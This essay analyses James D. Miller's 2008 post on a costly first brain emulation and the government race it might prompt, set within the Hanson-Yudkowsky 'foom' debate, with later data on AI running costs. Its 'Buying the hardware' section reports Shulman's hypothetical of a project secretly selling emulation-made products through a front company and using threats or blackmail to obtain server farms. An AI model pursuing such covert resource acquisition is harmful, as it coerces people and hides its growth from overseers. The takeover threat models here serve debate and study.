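# James D. Miller's "Billion Dollar Bots" (2008): a costly first machine mind and the race to follow it

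## The post and the debate it joined

"Billion Dollar Bots" is a short blog post by the American economist James D. Miller. It appeared on 22 November 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson then shared with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The two were having a long public argument about how suddenly advanced AI might arrive and whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else, and Miller was one of two guests who joined in. Miller supposes that the first machine mind will be a copy of a human brain running on a vast amount of hardware, far too expensive for practical use. Because everyone would know that computers get cheaper, people would expect cheap machine minds for years before they had them. Miller thought this expectation would be enough to start a race between governments.

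Miller has taught at Smith College in Massachusetts since 1996. His CV lists a law degree from Stanford, a doctorate in economics from Chicago, a popular book called *Game Theory at Work* (2003) and a long run of columns for an investors' magazine. His interest in AI was public by the year of the post. An older résumé lists a talk at the 2008 Singularity Summit, a conference on the prospect that machine intelligence will abruptly transform the world. He published a book on the subject, *Singularity Rising*, in October 2012. The title of a later paper, "Expecting the Future: How AI's Potential Performance Will Shape Current Behavior", would also describe the 2008 post well.

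### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), by Hanson and Yudkowsky, collects the posts and a selection of readers' comments. They had a first exchange in June 2008 and returned to the subject in November. On 18 November Hanson listed points they agreed on: machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, its impact would be almost unprecedented, and there were two feasible ways to achieve it.

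One way was to write an AI by hand, and the other was whole-brain emulation, a computer program that copies the working of a particular human brain closely enough to think as that person does. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson has explained that you scan one person's brain and build a computer model that behaves as the original would in the same situation. If you give the model artificial eyes, ears, hands and a mouth, it can talk to you and hold down a job. Hanson guessed that emulation would come first, in roughly two to six decades, while Yudkowsky thought hand-built AI was more likely to come first. In the posts of 22 November, Hanson and Miller call a running emulation a "bot". That word was later replaced by "ems", which Hanson suggested in the comments and Yudkowsky accepted. Hanson later used the new term in the title of his book *The Age of Em*, which Scientific American's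 *When Simulations Replace Reality* introduces to a general audience.

In the debate, "foom" meant a very fast rise in one AI project's abilities, driven by the AI improving itself. Yudkowsky credited the underlying idea to I. J. Good, who had suggested that a smart mind could set off an "intelligence explosion" by making itself smarter. Yudkowsky argued that earlier sources of improvement had stayed roughly the same while their products accumulated. Natural selection produced cats, which did not redesign it, and humans produced science while still thinking with much the same brain as the first farmers. An AI able to rewrite its own code would instead use its gains to improve the machinery that produced them. Yudkowsky expected that below some threshold, an AI would not be capable enough to improve itself much, and progress would stay flat. Above it, each improvement would help with the next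 and ability would shoot up. In Hanson's summary of this view, a single computer might go within days from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

Hanson also expected rapid change. Based on earlier transitions (animal brains, humans, farming, industry), he projected that the next one would bring an economy that doubles every week to every month. But he doubted that one project would have such growth to itself. He gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%.

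"Friendliness" meant an AI having goals that are good for people; the nearest term today is alignment. On 16 November Hanson wrote as though an "unfriendly" competitor were simply one that dominated the rest. Yudkowsky objected that a mind stronger than all others could still be perfectly friendly if it did not kill people or order them about, and Hanson reworded the sentence. Yudkowsky had a separate term for dominance, "winner-take-all", which he applied to a technology that tends to give whoever leads in it the option of dominating everyone else. He stressed that the technology would still count even if the winner never used that option. Miller uses "friendliness" in his post but not "winner-take-all", though he does write of "winning the bot race".

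### An investor's question

The November round opened on the 12th with Hanson's post "Fund UberTool?", which casts the reader as a venture capitalist reviewing a business plan. A firm called UberTool has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another, and it wants to spend millions on many rounds of this improvement. It may sell some minor patents, but it will keep the main advances for its own toolmakers until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. At that point it would, in Hanson's phrase, "take over the world". The prize is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify the money. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even that tiny chance. By his count, no more than three such bursts of mutual improvement in human history had been big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

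Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the firm would need something on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming and industry, and then added that farming really set the bar too low. If an investor could say without exaggeration that an innovation looked much larger than farming, why should its impact not be at least as large? He also said he would distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows and return on investment, since people who truly believed in such a plan would not behave that way. (The builders in Miller's post would give him no trouble on this score. They expect to lose money.)

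In his next two posts, Hanson compared the imaginary firm with a real team. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had argued in 1962 that computers could form a rapidly improving set of tools, each helping to build the next. He then led a skilled team that spent years trying to build such a set. In 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. It is hard to think of a team better placed to carry out the UberTool plan. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed, without having become dramatically more productive even at making tools. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users. So he did not blame the failure on a few missing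 insights, and doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have made much difference. He asked why, if the UberTool plan was unreasonable, it was reasonable to fear a small team of AI minds improving themselves.

Yudkowsky's full answer came on 26 November, four days after Miller's post, in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". He argued that Engelbart's tools didn't help with the part of the work that mattered. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing consists of fighting the typewriter, a hoped-for gain of 20% shrinks to 2%, because the computer doesn't help the brain come up with good sentences. A small team also gets most of its progress from outside. If it creates only 1% of the advances it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds it up by half a percent. Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed if he had tried to outpace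 the rest of the world, but said it would be "a different story" for a tool that was itself a mind and could take over more and more of the intellectual work that others do.

So Engelbart's case settles less than Hanson hoped. It is good evidence that better tools in human hands do not put one team far ahead of everyone else, but the two men hardly disagreed about that. We can learn little from it about machines that do the thinking. Emulations are an awkward case for both men. An emulation is a human mind, with human abilities and limits, which suits Hanson's way of reasoning from economic history. But its owner can copy it and speed it up, and it can do the research that Engelbart's computers had to leave to people.

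### Three posts on one day

Three posts dated 22 November 2008 were about emulations. Hanson's "Emulations Go Foom" came first, then "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" by Carl Shulman, the other guest, and then Miller's post.

Hanson thought the first successful project would probably be no more than about a year ahead of its rivals. It could grow very rich, he argued, but leaks and competition would keep it from taking over the world. Shulman argued that a project whose emulations cost less than its engineers could use huge numbers of emulations to make better ones and, given enough hardware, get far ahead of everyone else. Miller expected the first emulation to be slow and extremely expensive, and thought the danger would come from what governments did while they waited for cheap ones.

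In the comments on his own post, Hanson compared Shulman's remarks to "crazy paranoid rants" and asked whether any social scientist found them remotely plausible. Miller, a social scientist, replied "Yes" and argued that under some conditions a purely selfish person would gain by killing everyone else. But in the comments on Shulman's post, Miller disputed the claim that owning the best emulations would bring a financial advantage.

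Miller's own post takes up little more than two pages of the book. The billions in its title are the value of the hardware. Miller wrote that the first bot "might run on hardware worth billions of dollars", which its makers would rent for a short time at a fraction of that sum. They would do it for the prestige and a place in the history books, even at a large loss. The post describes no windfall for the first project. Others in the debate wrote about such gains. Hanson described many trillions in extra profit for a leading firm, and Shulman described revenues that would pay for further research. In Miller's post, the great prize comes later, with cheap bots, and governments compete for it.

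Miller gave no date for the first emulation and no figure for the years of waiting, and he did not explain how anyone would scan a brain. He also said nothing about self-improvement, which is more surprising for a contribution to this debate. He connected his post to that subject eight days later, in a comment on a post by Yudkowsky. He suggested that Hanson was talking about the period after emulations arrive, when no group would dominate, and Yudkowsky about the period around an intelligence explosion, when one group might. Miller said both could be right if the gap between the two periods was long enough, and that his post had shown such a gap was likely.

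This is only partly true. Miller argues that cheap emulations would come some years after the first one. If the explosion requires cheap emulations, as it does in Shulman's account, then those expensive early years do delay it. They would not delay a hand-built AI, which Yudkowsky expected to come first.

### What became of the post

Few people responded to the post. Hanson and Yudkowsky print two comments beneath it. In one, Hanson complained that Miller, like Yudkowsky and Shulman, assumed people would think they were in a total war, and said there need not be a "race" to "win". In the other, Miller asked him to consider what the mathematician John von Neumann, who had advocated a first strike on the Soviet Union, would have done. Hanson had promised a longer reply, and "Total Tech Wars" appeared on 29 November. It opens with quotations from Yudkowsky and Shulman but not from Miller.

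The larger debate continued after 2008. The page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* on the LessWrong Wiki lists a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, another post by Hanson in 2014, and an exchange in 2017 over AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program. Hanson was still writing about foom in 2022. He later appeared on the writer Richard Hanania's podcast, and Hanania recounts in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson still thought it highly unlikely that a fast takeoff would end the world.

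The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published the debate as a book in 2013, with "Billion Dollar Bots" as chapter 17. Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote fifty-two of the fifty-five posts that come before the book's postscript, Shulman wrote two, and Miller wrote one. Miller's CV lists the chapter among his academic articles, under 2013.

A year earlier, members of the forum LessWrong had been rereading the debate one post at a time. They summarized Miller's post in a single sentence about an alternative scenario with "lots of cloud computing", leaving out the years of expectation and the race. The discussion was about his new book. One reader asked whether it was worth buying, and another recommended it for pointing out that belief in a coming singularity could itself be dangerous, because a nuclear power that believed, even mistakenly, that a hostile country was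 close to building such an AI might attack to stop it. Nobody mentioned that the post had already treated expectations as a danger.

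## Miller's scenario: an expensive first machine and years of expectation

Miller begins by saying that a bot takes both hardware and software, and that the better one is, the less you need of the other. So a team with poor software could use more computers instead of waiting for better software. An emulation program might spend most of its computing on details of the brain that don't affect thought, but it would still work on a big enough machine.

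Renting makes such a machine more affordable, because cloud companies can quickly switch their computers from one job to another. Miller imagines a group that has $300 million to spend on hardware and is waiting until that is enough to make a bot. The group would need perhaps a thousand hours of computing to prove that it had made one, and it could use off-peak time because the hours needn't be consecutive. Miller roughly estimates that $300 million would then rent about $3 billion of hardware for that long.

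The years of expectation would begin with that first bot, because everyone would apply Moore's law (the long-running tendency of computing to get exponentially cheaper) to it. "Bot expectations will radically change the world," Miller wrote.

### The price of an hour's thought

Miller gave no hourly price, but spending $300 million on a thousand hours works out to $300,000 an hour, or one ten-thousandth of the hardware's purchase price. That rent is high for off-peak time, since an owner who charged it around the clock would recover the purchase price in about fourteen months. Miller also guessed that the first bot might take ten seconds to do one second's worth of human thinking. At that speed, the thousand hours would yield a hundred hours of thought, about two and a half working weeks, at $3 million an hour.

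If a cheap bot is one that costs $30 an hour, the cost has to fall by a factor of 100,000, or about 16.6 halvings. At one halving every 18 to 24 months, a common assumption based on Moore's law, that would take 25 to 33 years. This fits Miller's statement that people would expect bots to dominate the economy "within their lifetime". If the cost fell tenfold every year, the wait would be five years.

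The desire for prestige lengthens the period of expectation in Miller's scenario. The first bot arrives when its price drops to the most that anyone is willing to lose on it. If some billionaire would lose $3 billion instead of $300 million, it arrives 3.3 price halvings sooner, which is five to seven years at the pace of Moore's law. The date of cheap bots doesn't move, so the period of expectation gets longer by the same amount. If nobody would pay for a place in the history books, the first bot would appear when it was nearly worth using, and there would be little warning of cheap bots.

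The same sums help explain Miller's comment, under the post "Singletons Rule OK", that Hanson and Yudkowsky could both be right if the gap was long enough. At $3 million an hour, nobody would use an emulation to design better emulations. The feedback in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* likewise begins only once emulations cost less than engineers. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, the price must first fall 30,000-fold, which takes 22 to 30 years at the pace of Moore's law. Rivals would have that time to catch up with the first project, much as Hanson expected, and Yudkowsky's explosion could still follow.

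Miller's own first premise, however, implies a shorter gap. If better software reduces the need for hardware, programmers as well as chipmakers will be cutting the cost of emulations. The programmers would also have a working emulation to experiment on, and could remove parts of the program to see whether it still thinks. Shulman assumed that thousands of human engineers would be making substantial progress of this kind before emulations became cost-effective. Five years would still be much longer than the days in which Yudkowsky thought an AI might take off, but not so much longer than the one-year lead Hanson gave the first project.

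Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, has since modeled how running cost bears on an explosion. He asks when AI progress would keep accelerating by itself with a fixed stock of computers and a fixed number of human researchers. Capability, in his model, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research it does per unit of computing on those tasks. The explosion happens only if two rates of return are both above one:

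efficiency return = λη/β

capability return = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

η measures how strongly better technology raises efficiency, and μ measures how strongly it shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. A low λ means researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work, a high β means new ideas quickly get harder to find, and σ measures how easily progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another. If the return for efficiency is above one, doubling cumulative research more than doubles the supply of automated research. If the return for capability is above one, doubling cumulative research more than doubles the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research.

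Tadepalli estimates the capability return at 3.45 and the efficiency return at 1.07, with wide margins on both, and gets an explosion in 49% of his simulations. Explosions occur in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments, so it can't be used to estimate the overall odds of an explosion. But it supports Miller's instinct that a machine able to do research isn't enough to start an explosion while it remains expensive to run.

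### If hardware is not the obstacle

Miller assumes that hardware will be scarce when the first emulation runs. If computers are instead plentiful, but nobody knows how to scan a brain well enough or which features of a neuron matter, extra computers can't make up for that. Computers will keep getting cheaper while scientists work on the problem, so the first emulation may be cheap from the start.

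Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, considered this possibility for AI in general. They were responding to writers such as Hans Moravec, who argued that software for human-level AI would follow within about two decades once processing power on the scale of a human brain was cheap. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about their talk, Sandberg called the evidence that software would follow hardware in this way rather weak. Faster computers had brought large gains in chess and computer vision, but better software seemed to matter more in many fields. A billionfold increase in hardware since 1970 had not produced a nearly equal gain in machine intelligence. More money could not easily solve the problem either, because experiments take time and ten thousand people working for one year probably can't beat a thousand working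 for ten.

They concluded that when AI arrives is a clue to how fast it will grow. If hardware is the limit, AI comes early and runs on about the largest machine its makers can afford. Little computing power is left for more copies, so growth has to wait for more hardware. If software is the limit, AI comes late, when there is far more computing power than it needs. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses its title as the name for this second situation, in which large numbers of powerful AI systems could exist almost as soon as the first one does.

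Miller's scenario is the early, hardware-limited kind, but brain emulation doesn't guarantee that. Sandberg pointed out that a hardware overhang could also build up before emulation arrives, if neuroscience turned out to be the hard part, and Miller's post gives no reason to think it won't.

Sandberg worried that the machines would arrive suddenly, catching societies unprepared and leaving little time to make them docile, while Miller worried about what people would do with years of warning. I think both worries can be valid, since a government could use those years both to prepare and to compete.

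### Costly to train, cheap to run

Developers train today's leading AI systems on large amounts of data, rather than building emulations or writing the programs by hand. These systems therefore have two costs. The training cost is the one-time cost of producing the system, and the running cost is the cost of getting a given amount of work out of it afterwards.

Training needs an enormous number of chips, and when it ends, the developer can use the same chips to run the finished model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that these chips could run "millions" of copies. Ord writes that, on past trends, we might expect the first human-level systems to cost much less than human labor. This is nearly the reverse of Miller's scenario. The developer still spends a fortune on hardware, but spends it on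 making the machine, which is cheap to use by the time anyone sees what it can do.

Ord, however, described a change that makes Miller's version plausible again. Developers had found that a model gives better answers if it does more computing on each question, which they call inference scaling. If a new model needs a hundred times as much computing per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. Each tenfold increase in computing can also raise the running cost by up to ten times. The first human-level AI might then cost more than the people it could replace, at least for a while. Ord saw an advantage in this, because researchers could study such a system, and show it to world leaders, before it transformed society. In Miller's scenario, that demonstration is roughly what prompts governments to act. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* also lists fewer simultaneous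 copies and a more expensive first human-level AI among the likely effects.

One example is OpenAI's o3 model, which in late 2024 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. The contest's organizer, ARC Prize, called this version "quite expensive" in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. A cheaper version scored 75.7% within the contest's $10,000 limit. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) put the cost of the expensive version at about $3,000 per puzzle.

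A year later Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, tried to compare the hourly cost of AI agents with that of human software engineers. He used a chart from METR, an organization that measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before an AI fails at it more than half the time. A human engineer cost about $120 an hour. The agents cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour on the task lengths that suited them best, but o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage, about an hour and a half. This is Miller's gap on a small scale. If the pattern continued, Ord wrote, models would be "impractically expensive when they first reach those capabilities", and we would have to wait for the price to come down.

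The $350 figure is probably too high. Ord warned that METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models. His method also divides the full budget a model needs by the length of a task at the model's limit, but that budget has to be large enough for longer, more expensive tasks. Still, a model can clearly be cheap for ordinary work and very costly at the limit of its abilities.

### How long the expensive stage lasts

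The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen much faster than Moore's law would suggest. In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 got 33% on a test of PhD-level science questions and cost $37.50 per million tokens, the small pieces of text by which companies price their models. Twenty-one months later, a model called Phi 4 got 53% on the same test at 12 cents per million tokens, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Across six tests, Epoch AI found that the price of matching an older model fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. For GPT-4's level on the science questions, it fell 40-fold a year. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest drops were recent and might not last.

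The fall looks less extreme over a longer period. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the price per million input tokens falls 600-fold, from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to 10 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. The price therefore halved about every six months, and the later model is also far better.

Price per token can be misleading, because newer models often use many more tokens on each question. Gundlach and colleagues therefore calculated the cost of running whole tests between April 2024 and November 2025. They found that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, because competition keeps their markups low, and then adjusted for cheaper hardware. Better algorithms alone cut the price about threefold a year, more than cheaper hardware did. Over the same period,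 the cost of running the best available models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. So each new level of ability tends to be expensive at first and then quickly become cheap.

Applied to Miller's first bot, these rates give very different waits:

| How fast running cost falls | Time from $3 million to $30 an hour |
|---|---|
| Halves every 24 months | 33 years |
| Halves every 18 months | 25 years |
| Threefold a year (Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms alone) | 10 years |
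| Fivefold a year (Gundlach and colleagues, low estimate) | 7 years |
| Tenfold a year (Gundlach and colleagues, high estimate) | 5 years |
| Fortyfold a year (Epoch AI, science questions) | 3 years |

Emulations might not get cheaper this quickly. A developer can replace a language model with a smaller one of a different design, as long as its answers are as good. An emulation has to remain a copy of a particular brain, so programmers can change less of it.

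With learned AI, some expert work is already very cheap. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of them right at an average cost of under $3, which is less than 40 cents per hour of expert work for a problem that takes an eight-hour day. The problems were well defined and could be solved with known methods, whereas a physicist also has to decide what is worth calculating. Chandra and colleagues note that agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in physics by themselves, though they had solved important open problems in mathematics.

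Costs rise as the work becomes more open-ended. On the broader research tasks in *FrontierPhysics* (2026), GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting cost a median of $15.24 per task and took about an hour, and the most expensive 5% of its runs cost more than $90 each. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), evaluators gave five models 68 open mathematical conjectures, with a limit of $300 per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other models settled none. Its 66 failed attempts each reached the limit, for a total of nearly $20,000. It also disproved a third conjecture, but this didn't count because it cost $405.

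Ten thousand dollars for a new theorem is far more than 40 cents an hour, but far less than $3 million. Miller was right that the first machine to do something can be much too expensive for everyday use. He seems to have been wrong about how long that would last, at least for the kind of AI people have built. There has also been no single "first bot" to count from, because different abilities have arrived at different times, and some were cheap almost at once.

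### What people do while they wait

Fifteen years after the post, Miller wrote a book chapter on how expectations of AI could change behavior. Miller (2023), in *Expecting the Future*, suggests that people may save less if they think AI will make them extremely rich or bring catastrophe, since their savings would be of little use in either case. Young people may spend less on education if they believe AI will make their skills obsolete before they reach middle age. Politicians may borrow more because they expect a boom to pay off the debt. The chapter also considers conflict between the United States and China, but its discussion of households is new, since Miller had written almost entirely about governments in 2008.

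Expectations of AI could also lead people to save more. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models a world in which AI takes over people's work and the income goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of that control depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so people have a reason to build up wealth beforehand, even if it earns less in the meantime. In the main version of the model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition for wealth.

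Interest rates offer a way to test whether people really expect such a change. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that both hopes and fears about AI should push up long-term real rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. If you expect to be much richer in thirty years, you have less reason to save for them, and if you expect to be dead, you have less reason still. Lenders then have to offer more to attract your money. A textbook version of the rule is

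r = ρ + γg + δ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With impatience at 1%, γ at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. If people come to expect 10% growth, it rises to 11%. If they expect ordinary growth but a 5% yearly chance of extinction, it rises to 8%.

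Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and two colleagues first made the argument online. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within those decades or markets were badly underestimating it. Low rates fit poorly with both Miller's and Maresca's accounts of households. Both accounts imply high rates, even though people save less in Miller's and try to save more in Maresca's.

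The test depends on what growth would be like. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises the objection that economic growth "is not really one thing". It can mean more of the same goods, better goods, or entirely new ones. If a dollar will buy something in 2050 that no amount of money can buy now, such as a cure for aging, you may want to save more for 2050 even if you expect to be rich by then. Rates could then stay low even if everyone expects AI to change the world. The objection doesn't help much with extinction, because people who expect to be dead by 2050 have little reason to save for goods that arrive then.

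Even taken at face value, low interest rates in 2023 don't contradict the 2008 post. Miller predicted that expectations would change after people had seen a machine think like a human and could work out roughly when it would be cheap. By 2023 they had seen chatbots, but not a machine that thought like a human. And the race he feared could start once a few governments were convinced, even if the bond market as a whole wasn't.

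## Would the first project grow rich and stay ahead?

Miller's builders lose money on the first emulation, and he doesn't say what becomes of them. Hanson and Shulman, writing on the same day, were more interested in what happened next. Both thought a cheap emulation would be enormously valuable, but they disagreed about whether the company that made it could use the profits, or the emulations themselves, to get far ahead of everyone else.

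### Hanson's crowded field

In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson argued that a bot that costs more to run than any human's wage has little direct value, but exclusive rights to make one that costs less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Even a 1% chance of $5 trillion is worth $50 billion. Hanson didn't expect anyone to bet a trillion dollars on such odds, partly because clever-looking people make so many crazy claims that nobody with that much money would believe this one. But he expected dozens of groups to try once a 1% chance cost less than a billion dollars.

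Most projects would fail within a decade, and others would learn from their failures. When one succeeded, Hanson thought, its nearest rival would not be much more than a year behind. There were probably few different ways to emulate a brain, so rivals could copy a success without starting again. News of even a very expensive emulation would also attract enormous investment. Different teams might be the first to emulate a brain, the first to sell bots, and the first to make them really cheap.

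Hanson expected most of the savings to come from many small improvements, of a kind he thought Engelbart's team couldn't make without a wide community of makers and users. A project that hid its bots would lose that help. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum earlier in 2008, Hanson guessed that the first machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. The new wealth would go to owners of real estate and of businesses that build, maintain or supply the machines, a much larger group than the inventors.

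The leader might still make many trillions in extra profit, and its home country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. Hanson thought this inequality would be large but of a familiar kind, and that leaks would limit it.

Shulman replied in the comments that companies often keep technical secrets for months, and that armies have kept them for much longer. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists supported Communism, but it was better at keeping secrets from the Nazis. An emulation project could also scan people with a shared ideology and copy them by the million. Hanson answered that he had claimed only that human projects leak far more than humans did to chimpanzees, not that secrets couldn't be kept. He also doubted that copies would stay loyal to one another, since even twins fight.

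### Shulman's growth equation

In Shulman's own post, a project with cost-effective emulations no longer has to find and train experts, because it can copy the ones it has, and its research is limited only by its hardware. He put this in terms of three quantities. Knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving the design. Hardware, h, is the amount of computing the project has. Efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it rises as knowledge accumulates. Knowledge then grows at the rate

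ds/dt = h × e(s)

Suppose a project starts with 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge and enough hardware to run 10,000 emulated researchers. What happens next depends on how much each gain in knowledge adds to efficiency:

| How efficiency rises with knowledge | First doubling of knowledge | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| As its square root | 10 months | 14 months | 20 months |
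| In proportion | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| As its square | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks |

In the top row, improvements get harder to find faster than the growing workforce can compensate, so progress slows. In the middle row, growth is exponential. In the bottom row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the equation reaches infinity after a year, though a real project would hit some physical limit first. Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return in today's AI research at 1.07, close to the middle row's return of exactly one.

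Ten times the hardware divides every number in the table by ten. The same history happens faster, but strictly speaking, hardware can't change which row you are in, so it can't turn steady doubling into an "immediate explosion", as Shulman wrote that a tenfold increase could. The speed can still matter a great deal, because with little hardware the feedback may be too slow to notice beside the work of human engineers and the falling price of chips.

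The equation also helps explain why Hanson and Shulman drew such different conclusions from the same one-year lead. If two projects in the middle row have equal hardware and one is a year behind, it follows the other's path a year later, so the lead stays at one year. At the original speed, the leader has 2.7 times as much knowledge as its rival. If both have ten times the hardware, it has 22,000 times as much. But if leaks give the rival everything the leader knew a month ago, the leader has only 2.3 times as much, even with the extra hardware. So the argument depends less on the length of the lead that Hanson guessed than on how fast research goes and how quickly its results get out.

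### Buying the hardware

Shulman thought a government would probably take over such a project and give it a large share of the country's computers. If the company somehow stayed independent, it could buy hardware with its earnings. Hanson had said customers and regulators might take months or years to accept bots, but Shulman suggested selling products nobody would recognize as a bot's work. Sped-up emulations could produce music, books and computer games, which the project would sell online through a company it had quietly bought. The income would pay for more research, which would cut the cost of emulated labor and make more products profitable. The project could also secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives and use promises, threats or blackmail to get time on their server farms.

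Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion". He argued that the wealth from profits doesn't make you better at finding new ways to get wealthier, and that anyone else with money can invest in research too. Yudkowsky replied that the owner of the cheapest emulations gets the cheapest research. Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost, which is what you give up by using something one way instead of another. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $10 an hour to run and rents for $100. A company that keeps the engineer for its own research gives up $100 an hour in rent, the same amount a rival would pay to hire one.

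Yudkowsky said that the leader still gets its emulations "wholesale instead of retail" and that this advantage grows over time. Hanson answered that if buying from yourself helped that much, companies would form big cooperatives to do it, but in practice conglomerates usually work better after they break up.

Hanson's argument works if the leader is willing to rent out its best emulated engineers. Shulman gave a good reason why the leader might refuse. Selling the technology would probably mean losing sole control of it, and a few more months of secret improvement could make it far more valuable. If the leader refuses, rivals can't hire the engineers at any price. The leader still gives up other uses of the hardware, but it gets more research from each machine than a rival can.

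### Miller and the second-best firm

Miller then responded to Shulman's claim that if only one project knew how to make a cost-effective emulation, it would get a vastly higher return on research spending than anyone else. Miller imagined a firm A that has this design and a firm B that needs a lot of time and money to develop one. He agreed that A could do more with a dollar. But he argued that B can raise all the money it wants if investors expect it to earn an economic profit in the long run, meaning more than they could earn by putting the money elsewhere, so A's higher earnings give it no financial advantage.

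Shulman accepted this, provided that lenders can count on being repaid and that B can ask for loans without a government seizing the project. A firm planning an intelligence explosion could promise absurdly high interest, but if it succeeded, no court could make it pay, so its creditors would have to rely on its honor.

Miller's argument is sound if investors still expect B to make a profit, and it removes one common reason for expecting the first project to win. But if A is improving so fast that it will own the market before B has anything to sell, investors have no reason to expect a profit, and B can't raise the money. Capital markets can therefore help B stay close to A only while investors think B can still compete.

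### Investing in the end of money

Miller returned to the investors' side of the question in a 2012 chapter, *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*. He supposed that a company trying to build a human-level AI will either fail and lose its investors' money, make them rich, or cause a foom that makes all past investments worthless. The foom might kill everyone or make everyone so rich that old savings no longer matter.

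A small investor can't affect which of these happens, and so compares the company's shares with something safe, such as a government bond. If there is a foom, both become worthless, so the investor can ignore that outcome when choosing between them. Miller compared a project with a 50% chance of riches and a 50% chance of failure with another that has a 1% chance of each and a 98% chance of a foom. In both, if money keeps its value, the shares have a 50% chance of beating the bond, so a selfish investor should like the two projects equally.

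Once the company has built its AI, Miller wrote, it can either let the AI improve itself without limit (a "foom") or hold it back and get rich. Investors will want the company to promise to hold it back. That promise is easy to believe if a foom would kill everyone, but nobody will believe it if a foom would be wonderful for everyone, because then even the investors would prefer the foom. A company might therefore find it easier to raise money if its software could not work with methods for making AI friendly.

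Competition increases the danger. Suppose each company must decide how powerful to make its AI without knowing how much power it can safely control. If AI is easy to lose control of, some rival will probably destroy the world whatever the company does. The company's decision matters mainly if AI is hard to make powerful, so the company plans for that case and chooses more power than it would without rivals. Its rivals reason the same way, which gives it still more reason to take the risk.

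Miller explained the idea more simply in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*. If an asteroid may be about to destroy the Earth, he said, you should bet everything you have that it will miss, because you will never have to pay if you lose. The interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, pointed out that investors can't stop an asteroid but can refuse to fund a dangerous company. Miller answered that one person's refusal would change almost nothing. Someone else would fund the company, or another company would build the AI, so you might as well share the profits.

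In a commentary published with the chapter, Hanson accepted Miller's logic but rejected his assumptions. Miller had imagined one publicly traded company developing the entire system in one go and remaking the world before anyone could react. Hanson thought a private company was more likely to try something so risky. Most private companies are run by a single controlling owner, who would probably consider outcomes in which money loses its value. He later told Muehlhauser that he expected a whole industry, with each firm making a small part of the product and competing with several others to make that part. Miller conceded that the chapter was worthless to anyone who thought a foom unlikely enough, but he considered the chance significant.

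Bayesian Investor's *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), a review of the book that contains the chapter, argued that small investors would hardly know such a project existed and could rarely tell an AI on the verge of rapid, runaway self-improvement from one that would merely make some people rich.

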